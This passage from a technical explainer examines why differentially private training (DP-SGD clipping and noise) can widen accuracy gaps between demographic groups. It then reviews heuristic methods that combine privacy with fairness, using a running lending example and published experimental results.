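The noise in DP-SGD doesn't depend on group size either. Suppose each training step uses a random 1% of the lender's records, about 100 from the large group and 20 from the small one, with C = 1 and σ = 4. If all the gradients in a group had length 1 and pointed in the same direction, the large group would contribute 100 to the sum and the small group 20. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 4, which is 4% of the large group's contribution and 20% of the small group's.

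Gradients partly cancel within a group, so *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) uses a rule of thumb that the signal, or the strength of the pattern a model can learn about a group, grows with the square root of the group's size, while the noise stays constant. By this rule, the signal from 20 people is a tenth as strong as the signal from 2,000. The rule is not a theorem, but it fits the paper's experiments, in which private models stayed useful for majority groups while accuracy collapsed for underrepresented ones.

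In these examples, a group's number of records matters, not its share of the data. If the lender had ten times as many records from both groups, the small group would still make up one sixth of the data, but the noise would be a tenth as large relative to that group's contribution.

Tests of whether a group's share of the data affects the gap have given mixed results. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, removed records from three datasets to change the ratio between two groups, and found no noticeable effect on how much private training increased each group's loss. Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 20 studies, describe a smile detection experiment by Farrand and colleagues in which the accuracy gap grew significantly only when one group was 999 times as large as the other.

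Differential privacy can widen the accuracy gap even when groups are the same size. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, sampled about 14,000 men and 14,000 women from the Adult dataset. With DP-SGD at ε = 3.41 and δ = 10⁻⁶, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 69.9% for men and from 92.2% to 88.5% for women, so the gap grew by about 7 points.

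### Clipping

Clipping can favour one group even without noise. Suppose the lender's model has only two parameters, so each record pushes it in some direction on a flat map. In one training step, each of 100 records from the large group pushes east with length 1, and each of 20 records from the small group pushes north with length 5. The lender clips at C = 1.

| | Without clipping | With clipping |
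|---|---|---|
| Large group's total push | 100 east | 100 east |
| Small group's total push | 100 north | 20 north |
| Direction of the update | 45° north of east | 11° north of east |
| Length of the total push | 141 | 102 |

Clipping reduces the small group's share of the update from a half to a sixth. With a small learning rate, the large group's loss falls as fast as it did without clipping, but the small group's loss falls only a fifth as fast.

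Small groups often have long gradients. In logistic regression, a record's gradient is the model's error on that record (the predicted probability minus the actual outcome) multiplied by the record's data. It is long if the model is very wrong about the person or if the data values are large. A model usually learns the most common patterns first, so its errors on the small group stay large after those on the large group have shrunk. Demelius and colleagues report that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found larger gradients for underrepresented groups. Clipping slows the learning that would have made those gradients shorter.

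A group doesn't have to be small for this to happen. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* notes that clipping also suppresses the gradients of groups that a model easily confuses with others. Tran and colleagues trained a small neural network on bank-marketing records and found that whichever group had longer gradients also had the larger increase in loss. Records with larger input values tended to have longer gradients.

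Setting C = 5 would avoid clipping in the example and so remove the bias against the small group, but the noise would be five times as large, with a standard deviation of 20. The small group's contribution would be 100, so the noise would still be 20% of it. For the large group, the noise would rise from 4% of the contribution to 20%. A lender that chooses C for the best overall accuracy, which depends mostly on the large group, may therefore set it too low for the small group.

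### Direction and length

Clipping shortened the total push in the example and turned it by 34 degrees. Esipova and colleagues argue that the change in direction causes most of the accuracy gap. Adjusting the learning rate can make up for the shorter push but can't correct its direction. The error in direction also recurs because clipping affects the same groups step after step, whereas the noise averages zero and tends to cancel out over many steps.

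To separate the two effects, they write the clipped gradient of a batch as

ḡ = M · (‖ḡ‖/‖g‖) · g,

where g is the gradient without clipping, ‖ḡ‖/‖g‖ is the factor by which clipping shortens it, and M is a rotation. They then trained two kinds of network on MNIST with about 500 images of the digit 8, without adding any noise. One kind used gradients of the right direction and the wrong length, and the other used gradients of the right length and the wrong direction.

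| Error in the gradients | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

The error in direction reduced accuracy more on both digits, and by a much larger margin on the rare one. However, in the same paper's main MNIST experiment, a network trained without clipping or noise recognised only 84.3% of the 8s. The two experiments therefore probably used different training settings, which can matter as much as the error in direction.

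Other evidence comes from a modified clipping rule that shrinks nearly all gradients by the same factor, which keeps the direction of the average gradient almost intact. At ε = 5.90, it reduced the extra accuracy gap between 2s and 8s from 49 points to 13. The modified method also used a learning rate ten times higher than ordinary DP-SGD, which may account for some of the improvement.

Esipova and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of length and direction can't be completely separated, because each one's share depends on which error is applied first. In the example above, the small group's loss falls at a rate of 4.17 without clipping and 0.83 with it (in units of the learning rate). If you shorten the push first and then turn it, the turn accounts for 65% of the slowdown. If you turn it first, the turn accounts for 90%. Direction is the main cause in this example under either order,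 but its exact share is a matter of convention.

### Splitting a group's extra loss

Tran and colleagues combine clipping and noise in one formula. They measure fairness by a group's excess loss, which is the expected loss of the private model on that group minus the loss of the best non-private model. By this measure, private training is fair if every group has the same excess loss, but that does not guarantee equal accuracy or equal opportunity.

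For one step of DP-SGD, they approximate group a's expected loss as the sum of three parts:

- the ordinary step: L_a(θ) − η⟨g_a, g⟩ + (η²/2) · E[g_Bᵀ H_a g_B]
- the clipping term: η⟨g_a, g − ḡ⟩ + (η²/2) · (E[ḡ_Bᵀ H_a ḡ_B] − E[g_Bᵀ H_a g_B])
- the noise term: (η²/2) · Tr(H_a) · C²σ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ, L_a(θ) | The parameters before the step, and the average loss on group a's records |
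| η | The learning rate |
| g_a, g | The average gradient of group a's records, and of all records |
| ḡ | The average gradient of all records after clipping |
| g_B, ḡ_B | The same averages for the random batch used in this step, before and after clipping |
| ⟨u, v⟩ | The inner product, which is large and positive when u and v are long and point the same way |
| H_a | The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply group a's loss curves |
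| Tr(H_a) | The trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, which measures the total curvature |
| C, σ | The clipping length and the noise multiplier |
| E | The average over the random choice of batch |

The first part is the same as in training without privacy, so the excess loss from this step is the sum of the other two. The formula is for noise added to the average gradient. If the lender instead adds noise to the sum of the gradients before dividing by the batch size, as in DP-SGD, the noise term must also be divided by the square of the batch size.

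In the clipping term, η⟨g_a, g − ḡ⟩ is the progress that group a loses because clipping changed the update. In the map example, this loss is 3.33η for the small group and zero for the large one. The rest of the clipping term depends on curvature, and Tran and colleagues found it negligible in their experiments.

They also prove a condition under which clipping must harm one group more than another, assuming a convex and smooth loss, a small learning rate and batches whose gradients vary little. Clipping can do unequal harm well before this condition is met. With the lender's group sizes, C = 1 and an average gradient of length 1 in the large group, the condition applies only if the small group's average gradient is more than 30 times as long. In the map example it was five times as long, and clipping already did the small group much more harm. Esipova and colleagues found the same weakness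 on the Adult dataset, where, at every step they checked, the bound behind this condition failed to detect the harm from clipping.

### Curvature and distance from the boundary

Noise moves the parameters in a random direction, so to a first approximation it raises a group's loss as often as it lowers it. But if the loss curves upwards, a move that raises the loss raises it by more than the opposite move lowers it, so the average loss rises. The rise is greater when the loss curves more sharply, which is why the noise term contains the trace of the Hessian.

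For logistic regression, one record contributes q(1 − q)‖x‖² to the trace, where q is the predicted probability of repayment and ‖x‖ is the length of the applicant's data vector. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 for an applicant at 50%, who is on the decision boundary between "yes" and "no", and 0.0099 for one at 99%. If their data vectors have the same length, noise therefore adds about 25 times as much loss for the first applicant as for the second.

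Decisions near the boundary also flip more easily. In the earlier example of output perturbation at ε = 0.1, an applicant with a noise-free score of 0.2 had a 40% risk of refusal, while an applicant with a score of 2 had a 0.4% risk. If the applicants who would repay mostly score about 0.2 in the small group and about 2 in the large one, the noise would lower the small group's true-positive rate by about 40 points and hardly change the large group's, which would violate equal opportunity.

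Output perturbation has no clipping, so it provides a test of noise alone. Tran and colleagues show that the difference between a group's excess loss and the average excess loss is then approximately

½ · Δ²σ² · |Tr(H_a) − Tr(H)|,

where H is the Hessian for everyone and Δ = 2/(nλ) is the sensitivity of the weights from the section on stability, with n records and a penalty of strength λ. With ten times as many records and the same σ and λ, this difference is a hundred times smaller. In their experiments with logistic regression, groups with more curvature lost more from the noise, and the relationship weakened as ε rose from 0.005 to 0.5. These experiments show correlations, since nobody changed the curvature while holding everything else fixed.

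### Neural networks

The theory above approximates a single step, and the result on clipping assumes a convex loss. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, instead analyse the whole training of a small neural network whose loss is not convex. In their model, each class has a common type of example and a rare type, and each type has its own distinguishing feature. The rest of the input is random clutter. One part of their upper bound on a type's loss comes from privacy noise and is proportional to

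1 / (Λ · γ · F).

γ is the type's share of the data. Λ is the clipping factor, C divided by the typical length of the type's inputs. F is the feature-to-noise ratio, the strength of the distinguishing feature divided by the standard deviation of the DP noise. All else equal, halving a type's share doubles its bound.

If this model's bound is a good guide, long inputs hurt a group when the extra length is irrelevant detail and help when it is useful information. A stronger feature makes the inputs longer, so clipping removes more, but the feature also stands out more from the noise. The second effect is larger, because the product Λ · F rises with the strength of the feature. More irrelevant detail lowers Λ without raising F.

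The bound also shows why longer training is a poor remedy. A rare type needs more steps because the part of its loss that training removes falls more slowly. But for a fixed privacy guarantee, more steps require more noise at each step, and the privacy part of the bound grows with the square root of the number of steps.

Xu and Chen's simulations also show that accuracy can fall suddenly while the loss rises gradually, because a prediction changes only when the noise outweighs the feature. This might explain why Berrada and colleagues' private network stopped labelling any image as a cat once 90% of the cats were missing. The theorem covers only a simple network and artificial data, and it can't be used to predict the size of a gap because its constants are hidden.

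### Rare cases

Small groups may also lose more accuracy because they contain people unlike anyone else in the data. Suppose only one of the lender's past applicants earned her whole income from a yearly harvest, and she repaid. If nothing else in the data shows whether such applicants repay, the model can learn to approve them only from her record. At ε = 0.1, her record can change any applicant's chance of approval by at most 5.0 percentage points, so the private model can learn almost nothing from it.

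Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turns this idea into a theory. He defines memorisation of a person's label as the probability that a model trained with that person's record predicts the label correctly, minus the probability for a model trained without it. He counts a label as memorised if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. This is the quantity that leave-one-out unfairness measures, applied to a person's own record and the correct answer. By the formula from the section on stability, the difference cannot exceed 0.5 for any DP method with ε below ln 3 ≈ 1.1, ignoring δ. At ε = 8, the definition of DP no longer rules out memorisation, although clipping and noise still make it harder.

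An accurate model may need to memorise some labels. Feldman treats the population as a mixture of many types, a few common and most rare, so a sample of n people will include many types only once. Some of these types make up about 1/n of the population, and learning the label of their one example helps the model predict for future applicants of the same type. Others are so rare that learning the label is almost useless. A single example does not show whether its type is common enough to matter, so the most accurate method memorises both kinds.

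A model that does not memorise can be much less accurate. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 types, where the frequency of the i-th most common type is proportional to 1/i, and a sample of n = 50,000. About 17% of the sample are the only examples of their type, and each one that the model gets wrong raises the expected error by at least 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a method that only guesses the labels of these examples has an error rate about 7 points higher than the best possible method, whose error rate is about 15%.

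Common types avoid this loss of accuracy because a model can learn the right label from their other members. Groups with many rare cases therefore lose more accuracy, which is how Feldman explains the gaps that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured. A later theorem on long-tailed data, discussed below, makes the conflict precise.

The argument applies only to labels that a model cannot predict from other records. If harvest workers repay much like other applicants with similar debts, the model can predict their repayment without training on any harvest worker's record. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later information-theoretic proof that accurate learning on long-tailed data requires memorising single examples, but cautions that nobody knows how far such results apply to typical datasets.

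### Which causes are necessary?

Yao and Juarez sort the proposed causes into four layers and ask whether the gap could arise without each one. Their main fairness criteria are accuracy, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

| Layer | Possible cause | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| DP method | Noise | Yes |
| DP method | Clipping, or the choice of method | No |
| Model and training settings | Size and design of the model, learning rate, batch size | Probably not |
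| Training data | Too few records | Probably |
| Training data | Long inputs, poor data quality | Too little evidence |
| Underlying distribution | Groups at different distances from the boundary | Probably |
| Underlying distribution | Groups of different sizes | Probably not |

They consider the lower two layers decisive. They think a small dataset combined with unequal distances from the boundary is probably enough for private training to widen the gap, but that no single cause is. They cite a bound by Mangold and colleagues under which the effect of DP on several group criteria shrinks in proportion to √(p/n), where p is the number of parameters and n the number of records. Mangold and colleagues also found no significant difference between DP-SGD and output perturbation on photographs and census data, which suggests that clipping is not essential.

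This argument has two weak steps. Even if a small dataset and unequal distances are both necessary, it does not follow that they are sufficient together. The argument that they are necessary is also based only on noise and omits clipping. In the map example, clipping turns the update by 34 degrees whether the batch has 120 records or 120,000, even if both groups are equally far from the boundary. More data helps with clipping only if the lender uses it to raise C. Clipping can therefore be a major cause of the gap under DP-SGD without being necessary for gaps in general.

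Noise and clipping are hard to separate in experiments because the clipping bound C controls both. Their effects are also not additive. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's MNIST experiment, most of the lost accuracy on the 8s appeared only when clipping and noise were used together, so any division of the loss between the two would be arbitrary. Adding up Tran and colleagues' terms over all the steps does not explain the final gap either because, as Esipova and colleagues point out, the terms at each step compare the model with a different ideal.

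The effects of the groups' properties are just as hard to separate. Removing records from a group leaves the model with less information about it, and can also make the group's gradients larger, move its members closer to the decision boundary and make more of them rare cases. Yao and Juarez found few experiments that vary one of these properties while holding the others fixed, and none that measure the combined effect of batch size and dataset size.

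## Which heuristic methods combine privacy with anti-discrimination goals, and do they work?

Private training can reduce accuracy more for the lender's small group than for its large one, and even when it doesn't, the private model may be as unfair as an ordinary one. Researchers have therefore proposed methods that pursue privacy and a fairness criterion together. Most of them are heuristic, with a proven limit on ε but none on the gap between groups in the trained model. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024), in *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*, compared 13 earlier methods and found that ten had no theoretical guarantee about accuracy or the size of the fairness violation. With those ten, the lender can only learn the gaps by training a model and measuring them.

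### Anonymised tables

The first attempts came from data mining and mostly used privacy definitions other than DP. One such definition is k-anonymity, which requires each person in a published table to share identifying details, such as age and postal code, with at least k − 1 others. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) cites a 2015 method by Sara Hajian, Josep Domingo-Ferrer and others. The method edits patterns found in the data, such as "applicants from this district with large debts usually default", until they satisfy both k-anonymity and a fairness criterion.

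In 2014 Salvatore Ruggieri connected discrimination to a stricter definition, t-closeness, which requires the mix of some characteristic in each block of look-alike people to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. Suppose the lender sorts its past applicants into blocks and decides by block alone. The small group makes up 16.7% of the table. If its share of every block is within 5 percentage points of that, its share of each block is between 0.7 and 1.3 times its share of the table. Its approval rate must then be between 70% and 130% of the overall rate, whichever blocks the lender approves. With t = 0, demographic parity would hold exactly.

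This limits discrimination, but only for people in the table and only under rules that use nothing but the block. Coarsening a table also doesn't satisfy DP, because it adds no randomness. If everyone in Mr X's block defaulted, a reader of the k-anonymous table learns that he defaulted too.

### Adding a fairness penalty

In 2019 Depeng Xu, Shuhan Yuan and Xintao Wu combined pure DP with demographic parity in logistic regression. According to *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness* (2023), they add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises, then add noise to that quantity.

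The lender adds noise through the functional mechanism, which replaces the usual loss with a quadratic approximation, so the total loss over all records becomes a polynomial in the model's weights. With 20 columns of data, it has 20 linear and 210 quadratic coefficients. Each coefficient is a sum over past applicants, so one record can change it only by a limited amount, and Laplace noise hides that change. The lender then finds the weights that minimise the noisy polynomial. That step doesn't use the records again, so the lender uses all of its ε on the coefficients. Jiahao Ding and colleagues (2020) kept this design but added different amounts of noise to the coefficients of different attributes.

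The penalty grows with the covariance between group membership and score, which is zero when both groups have the same average score. But groups with the same average score can have different approval rates. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a score above zero. Everyone in the large group scores 0.2, while half the small group scores 2.2 and the other half −1.8. Both averages are 0.2, so the penalty is zero, yet the lender approves all of the large group and half of the small one.

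Even a penalty on the approval rates themselves would only discourage unfairness, not rule it out. Training leaves a gap whenever closing it would raise the loss by more than it would reduce the penalty, and nobody knows in advance how strong the penalty must be to bring the gap down to, say, 5 points. Noise then moves the model's weights away from the best compromise. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh point out that a model that met a fairness standard before the noise may not meet it afterwards. Finally, the penalty is calculated on past applicants, and a gap that was closed among them can reappear among new ones.

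*Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness* tested PFairDP, a rival system with separate, adjustable modules for privacy and fairness. PFairDP was about as fair as Xu, Yuan and Wu's basic model and much more accurate. However, the comparison favours PFairDP because PFairDP allows δ > 0, while the older model satisfies pure DP.

### The private Lagrangian dual, step by step

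The lender could also let the training process set the penalty for unfairness. Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2020) do this for neural networks in *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning*, using the Lagrangian dual, a technique from constrained optimisation. Each fairness constraint has its own penalty weight, called a multiplier, which rises as long as the model violates the constraint. The method protects the privacy of group membership only, and treats incomes, debts and repayment histories as public.

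The demographic parity constraint for each group requires the model's average output for that group to equal its average output for everyone. Training repeats the following steps. The first four run on every batch of records, and the last three run once per epoch (a full pass through the data).

| Step | Does it use group labels? | Does it spend privacy? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss | No | No |
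| Compute the gradient of the average output for everyone in the batch | No | No |
| Compute the same gradient for each group, clipping each record's part to length C_p | Yes | Yes, through the noise in the next step |
| Combine the gradients using the current multipliers, add Gaussian noise and update the network | Only through the step above | This noise pays for the step above |
| Measure each group's violation on the full dataset, clipping each output to C_d, and add Gaussian noise | Yes | Yes |
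| Raise each multiplier in proportion to its noisy violation, up to a maximum λ_max | No | No |
| Add up the privacy loss with an accountant | No | No |

Noise affects the batch updates far more than the multiplier updates. Suppose the lender uses batches of 120, with 20 people from the small group, and sets C_p = 10, C_d = 1, λ_max = 1 and a noise multiplier of 4. By Tran and colleagues' formulas, the noise in each measured violation has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, because the average covers all 2,000 members of the small group. In the batch updates, the noise in each parameter's gradient has a standard deviation of 4.2, although clipping limits the length of each record's whole gradient to 10. The lender also makes 100 batch updates for every multiplier update.

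The noise formula wrongly assumes that removing one person from a group of m people moves the group's average gradient by at most C_p/(m − 1). Suppose 20 gradients all have length C_p, and 19 point in one direction while the twentieth points in the opposite direction. Removing the twentieth moves the average from 0.9C_p to C_p, almost twice the supposed maximum. Doubling the noise would cover this case. The formula also uses the size of the smallest group in the batch, which is private information, so the lender should replace it with a fixed public minimum.

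Tran and colleagues tested the method at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ on bank-marketing records, Adult (which they call Income) and COMPAS. They compared it with a method by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, which applies randomised response to the group labels and then trains an ordinary fair model on the noisy labels. Each cell shows accuracy, followed by the largest gap between groups, in percentage points, on the named criterion.

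| Dataset and criterion | No privacy or fairness step | Fairness step, no privacy | Noisy labels | Private Lagrangian dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, demographic parity | 80.0%, 29.9 | 77.2%, 3.0 | 78.4%, 13.1 | 79.3%, 12.6 |
| Adult, demographic parity | 84.8%, 18.1 | 78.9%, 4.4 | 79.2%, 6.3 | 79.9%, 1.9 |
| Adult, equalized odds | 84.8%, 9.4 | 84.0%, 4.2 | 83.7%, 6.4 | 84.1%, 4.4 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 68.3%, 12.1 | 64.3%, 4.8 | 66.4%, 9.2 | 66.7%, 9.8 |
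| Bank with five age groups, equalized odds | 80.7%, 27.1 | 78.5%, 21.4 | 80.0%, 40.0 | 82.3%, 29.7 |

The Lagrangian method beat noisy labels in 27 of the 30 comparisons of accuracy or fairness. It reduced the gap substantially in several cases, most of all on Adult. But in three of the 15 combinations of dataset and criterion, including the last row, it produced a larger gap than a network trained with no fairness step. Noisy labels did especially badly with five age groups, because randomised response needs more noise when there are more possible answers.

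A larger ε made the Lagrangian models fairer and slightly less accurate. The noise affects only the fairness part of training, so with less noise the method enforces the fairness constraint more strictly, which lowers accuracy. The method also works if some people withhold their group. If only 40% of the lender's applicants disclosed theirs, the noise would have to be 2.5 times as large, and in Tran and colleagues' tests the fairness gaps were larger when more group labels were missing.

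### Changing the clipping

Other researchers modified DP-SGD itself to stop clipping from holding back groups with long gradients. Their target is an equal loss of accuracy across groups, not demographic parity or equalized odds. Xu and colleagues call their method, DPSGD-F, a heuristic. In each batch, it counts how many gradients in each group exceed a base length C₀ and adds noise to the counts. It then gives group k the clipping length

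C_k = C₀ · (1 + s_k/s),

where s_k is the share of the group's gradients that exceed C₀ and s is the share for the whole batch. It clips each record to its own group's length and adds noise scaled to the largest of these lengths. The counts need little precision, so they use only a small part of the privacy budget.

In the earlier map example, the large group's gradients have length 1 and the small group's have length 5. With C₀ = 1, every gradient in the small group exceeds C₀ and none in the large group does, so the small group's clipping length is 7 and the large group's is 1. No gradients are clipped, and the update points in the right direction. But with σ = 4, the noise rises from 4 to 28, which is 28% of each group's contribution. When both groups had a clipping length of 1, the noise was 4% of the large group's contribution and 20% of the small group's.

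DPSGD-F also protects the groups unequally. The noise is large enough to hide a gradient of length 7, so it hides the large group's gradients much more thoroughly than the small group's. The small group still has the full (ε, δ) guarantee, but the large group has a stronger one. Xu and colleagues accept this difference to equalise the loss of accuracy across groups.

Weighting records by group size would be simpler, but it would miss groups that have large gradients for other reasons. On Dutch census data with equal numbers of men and women, Xu and colleagues found that DP-SGD at ε = 2.66 and δ = 10⁻⁶ cut accuracy from 80.1% to 64.8% for men and from 77.4% to 72.8% for women.

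DPSGD-Global-Adapt, the modified clipping rule that Esipova and colleagues tested, needs no group labels. It multiplies every gradient shorter than a length Z by C₀/Z, and shrinks any longer one to length C₀. After each step, it raises or lowers Z based on a noisy count of the longest gradients. The count has about ten times as much noise as the gradients, so it adds almost nothing to ε.

This method is equivalent to DP-SGD with a clipping length that adapts during training and a learning rate that shrinks as the clipping length grows, because clipping gradients at Z and then multiplying both the gradients and the noise by C₀/Z gives exactly the same update. In the map example with Z = 5, the noise is 20% of each group's contribution.

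Esipova and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, where about 1% of the images showed an 8, and on CelebA, where the groups were people with and without glasses. They ran each method five times with δ = 10⁻⁶. The table shows accuracy.

| Method | MNIST, 2s | MNIST, 8s | CelebA, no glasses | CelebA, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
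| DPSGD-F | 89.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% | 79.7% |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

The privacy level was ε = 5.90 on MNIST and ε = 2.49 on CelebA. Both modified methods, DPSGD-F and DPSGD-Global-Adapt, helped the disadvantaged group without hurting the other. On CelebA, DPSGD-F made the private model more accurate for both groups but only reduced the extra gap caused by privacy from 6.4 points to 6.0. DPSGD-Global-Adapt reduced that gap to 3.6 points.

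These gains look smaller next to other results for ordinary DP-SGD. With 500 images of the digit 8, Xu and colleagues' ordinary DP-SGD network recognised 25% of the 8s at ε = 6.55, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's recognised 77% at ε = 6.23, which is better than any of the private methods in the table. The networks and training settings differed, so these results can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that part of the improvement comes from replacing poor settings. Demelius and colleagues also tested DPSGD-Global-Adapt and concluded that it may not be a robust solution, because its results depend on the choice of settings.

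Esipova and colleagues warn that their method only keeps privacy from making unfairness worse. If the lender's ordinary model discriminates because of biased data, the private model will probably discriminate too.

### Teacher ensembles

Mohammad Yaghini and colleagues based FairPATE on an earlier method called PATE, which resembles the voting method for private prediction. In PATE, separate "teacher" models take a noisy vote on how to label some public records, and the lender trains a "student" model on the resulting labels. FairPATE also discards any label that would push the difference in approval rates between groups beyond a chosen limit.

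Suppose the limit is 5 points, and the teachers have approved 50 of 100 public applicants from the large group and 8 of 20 from the small one. The gap is 10 points, so the system would discard another "yes" for the large group or another "no" for the small group until the rates were closer. The student then learns from labels that nearly satisfy demographic parity. The student's own decisions may still violate parity, because it can make different mistakes about the two groups, and new applicants can differ from the public ones. Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, summarise tests of FairPATE and a related version of DP-SGD at ε from 1 to 10. Accuracy was competitive at moderate privacy levels and fell steeply below ε = 2.

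### Fairness methods on synthetic data

A lender could avoid special training methods by making a private synthetic copy of its data, which consists of artificial records with similar statistics. Anything it does with the copy alone is post-processing, so it can apply any existing fairness method without further privacy loss. *SAFES* (2024) combines a private generator with a step that transforms the data to reduce discrimination, and reports much better fairness with relatively little loss of accuracy on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) builds fairness into the generator, partly by giving each protected group equal representation in every training batch.

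*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) is the largest comparison of fairness methods on private synthetic data. It uses data generated by AIM (Adaptive Iterative Mechanism), a leading generator for tables. AIM repeatedly selects a few columns, counts how often each combination of their values occurs, and adds noise to the counts. It then estimates a distribution that fits all the noisy counts and draws synthetic records from it.

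They used Adult (47,621 people), COMPAS (5,050), census income records from Utah (16,337) and 30,000 deliberately biased artificial records. For each dataset, they generated synthetic data at 12 privacy levels from ε = 0.05 to ε = 20, trained three kinds of classifier, and repeated the process with 20 random seeds. They tested eight fairness methods, which intervene at three stages.

| Stage | Methods | Typical result on AIM data |
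|---|---|---|
| Before training | Reweighing records, adjusting columns so that groups look alike, learning a new representation of the data | Reweighing was the most reliable but lowered accuracy. New representations nearly removed some gaps at a large cost in accuracy. Adjusting columns did little. |
| During training | Two ways of searching for an accurate model under a fairness constraint | Accuracy stayed close to that of models without a fairness step. One method reduced gaps moderately and the other hardly at all. |
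| After training | Flipping uncertain decisions, equalized-odds adjustment, and a version of it that keeps scores calibrated | The first two reduced gaps most for a given loss of accuracy. The third was inconsistent. |

Intervening after training gave the best overall compromise across the whole range of privacy levels, and Angelozzi and Arcolezi considered the advantage clearest at moderate ε. Weaker privacy made the synthetic data more useful but barely changed how much intervening before training improved fairness. Angelozzi and Arcolezi think intervening after training works better because it acts on the model's predictions and doesn't have to learn a correction from distorted data.

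The analysis combined accuracy (or F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) and the fairness gap into a single score, where lower is better. The best method applied after training beat the best one applied before training in 73% of comparisons, and the best one applied during training in 79%. Its average advantage over the best method applied before training was 0.02. For a model with 80% accuracy, that is equivalent to removing an 11-point gap without losing any accuracy. A developer might gain less, because the analysis picked the best method at each stage by its score on test data, while a developer would have to choose beforehand.

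They also compared models with and without a fairness step at the same ε, over 20,998 pairs of runs that included all the methods.

| Gap between groups | Average change from the fairness step | Share of pairs in which the gap shrank |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (equal opportunity) | 11.9 points smaller | 72.6% |
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 8.8 points smaller | 74.4% |
| Accuracy | 2.0 points larger | 40.0% |

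The fairness step usually improved equal opportunity and demographic parity, but it widened the accuracy gap more often than it narrowed it. The p-values are very small, but the runs come from only four datasets, so the results are weak evidence of how often the methods would help on a new one.

### Why a fair adjustment can widen the accuracy gap

The earlier table of 120 new applicants shows how equalized odds can conflict with equal accuracy. The model classified 80% of each group correctly, but its false-positive rate was 12.5% for the large group and 16.7% for the small one.

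Equalized-odds adjustment, introduced by Hardt and colleagues, changes some decisions at random. To equalise the rates here with the least loss of accuracy, it refuses 1.7% of the large-group applicants the model would approve and approves 5% of those it would refuse. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 16.7%. The small group gains nothing, and accuracy for the large group falls to 78.3%, so an accuracy gap of 1.7 points replaces a false-positive gap of 4.2 points.

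The random changes also reintroduce the arbitrary decisions that a stable model was supposed to prevent. An applicant from the large group whom the model would approve now has a small chance of being refused at random.

The lender needs to know each applicant's group to make these changes. Tran and colleagues note that US law prevents lenders from using racial identifiers when developing credit-scoring models. The most effective methods in Angelozzi and Arcolezi's comparison could therefore be the ones a lender is least free to use. Reweighing needs group labels only in the training data, and DPSGD-Global-Adapt doesn't need them.

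### Calibration records and weaker generators

The methods that act after training also need data to choose their adjustments. In their main experiments, Angelozzi and Arcolezi used a fifth of the real records in each dataset for this, and the DP guarantee did not cover those records. For the lender, that would leave 2,400 of its 12,000 past applicants unprotected.

They repeated the experiments with private synthetic records for calibration. The distortion was more noticeable below ε = 1, but flipping uncertain decisions and adjusting for equalized odds still gave the best results. This makes their main conclusion more convincing and shows that the lender can use these methods without exposing anyone's record.

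Results also depended on the synthetic data generator. With an alternative called MST, models trained on synthetic data remained much less accurate than models trained on real data, even at large ε. Methods for improving fairness narrowed the gaps between groups but could not restore information that the generator had lost. On Adult, reweighing MST data improved demographic parity but sometimes worsened equal opportunity. On COMPAS, learning a new representation of the AIM data occasionally removed one of the two outcomes, so no classifier could learn from the result.

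### Two proposals from 2026

Some recent work uses "privacy" in a different sense. In May 2026 Ekanayake and colleagues proposed training three networks together. A generator rewrites each applicant's data, a predictor estimates repayment from the rewritten data, and a discriminator tries to recover the applicant's group. The generator minimises

α · prediction loss + β · fooling loss + γ · fairness loss,

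where the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The fooling loss is smallest when the discriminator gives each group a probability of 50%. The fairness loss is the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that no goal dominates, and Ekanayake and colleagues report high levels of fairness and privacy with little loss of accuracy.

The method doesn't limit the influence of individual training records, so it is not differentially private and doesn't rule out membership inference. Its protection for the group label is also heuristic, because fooling one discriminator doesn't prove that a stronger one would fail. The fairness loss compares average probabilities, so it can be zero even when two groups have very different approval rates, as in the logistic regression example.

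*Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (Naidu, 2026) proposed including privacy exposure in the fairness criterion itself, on the view that a group that involuntarily bears more privacy risk deserves more benefit in return. It defines a group's Privacy-Cost Equity Ratio as the group's rate of positive predictions divided by its overfitting gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. This gap limits the success of one simple membership inference attack. The denominator has a small minimum value, normally 0.001, to prevent division by zero. Under this criterion, a system is fair if the ratio is the same for every group.

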